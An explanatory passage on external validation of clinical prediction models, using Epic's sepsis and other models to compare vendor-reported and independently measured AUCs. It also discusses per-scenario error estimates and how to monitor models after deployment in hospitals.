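External validation tests a finished model on data from another place or population. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* distinguishes tests of reproducibility, where the new patients are much like the old ones, from tests of transportability to another setting, where the patients differ. A membership model helps to tell which of these a study has tested. Good results on near-identical patients are weak evidence that the model will work in a different kind of hospital.

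Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation studies important but often neglected. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, found that 27 of 75 studies reported external validation and three had prospective evidence.

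A widely used commercial product shows what can happen without it. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, trains prediction models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to its customers. One model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) compared the company's own figures with those from independent studies.

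| Model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in independent studies | Range across study sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

For sepsis, all 11 site results were below the bottom of Epic's range. But the deterioration model did almost exactly as well as its developer had said, so a drop is not inevitable. Results also differed widely between sites, which the averages don't show. The readmission model's 0.51 came from patients receiving antibiotics at home, a much narrower group than the general inpatients at most of the other sites.

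Better folds would not have closed the whole gap for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the first version may have done poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input and its developers had tested it against nonclinical labels. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion and still give little useful warning.

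Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's internal validation, so external results can also be better than internal ones. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so none of them was a new group for the model. The study supports using the model after local tuning, but doesn't show how well it would work at a hospital that skipped this step.

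A good AUC does not mean that the same alarm setting will work everywhere. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another. The AUC also depends on what counts as a case. For the AUCs above, the researchers counted each hospital visit once. When they instead judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86.

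### New samples, several scenarios and monitoring

Testing a model on a probability sample of the cases in use removes the need to choose a fold scheme, and hospitals can get such a sample more easily than mapmakers can. The sixth hospital could run the readmission model for some months without showing anyone the predictions, then check them against whether every patient was readmitted within 30 days. This would directly measure the model's performance at that hospital, which data from the other five cannot do, but only for the period of the trial.

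If there is no time for this, the analyst can report an error estimate for each plausible use. The readmission model would then have separate estimates for returning patients, new patients and a new hospital, each labelled with the cases it describes. This does not require several models, because the final model trains on all the data. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about maps: changing the folds does not change the map as long as the model's settings and inputs stay the same.

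The scenarios can also form a continuous scale. Meyer and Pebesma group the training data by their inputs into fewer and fewer clusters, cross-validate each time, and plot the error against the dissimilarity index. A user who can tolerate a given error can read from the plot how much a case may differ from the training data. In the example with clustered points, this extended the usable range of the index from 0.50 to 0.79. The curve has no data to support it beyond the most unfamiliar cases that can be simulated with the training data.

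For changes that have not happened yet, such as a new treatment or a reform of hospital payments, the analyst can only monitor the model in use. Changes in the inputs can be detected first, because the hospital can repeat the classifier check every month without waiting for outcomes. Changes in the losses take longer to detect. One of the five hospitals has about 167 stays and 20 readmissions a month, so a monthly AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. A fall of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in one month's data, but it would be visible after a full year, when the standard error is about 0.02.

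Monitoring also becomes harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions. If nurses call every patient the model rates as high-risk and prevent half of these patients' readmissions, the predictions will look less accurate even though the model has not become worse. If it is ethically acceptable, a hospital can avoid this by withholding calls from a random sample of patients and measuring the error only on them.
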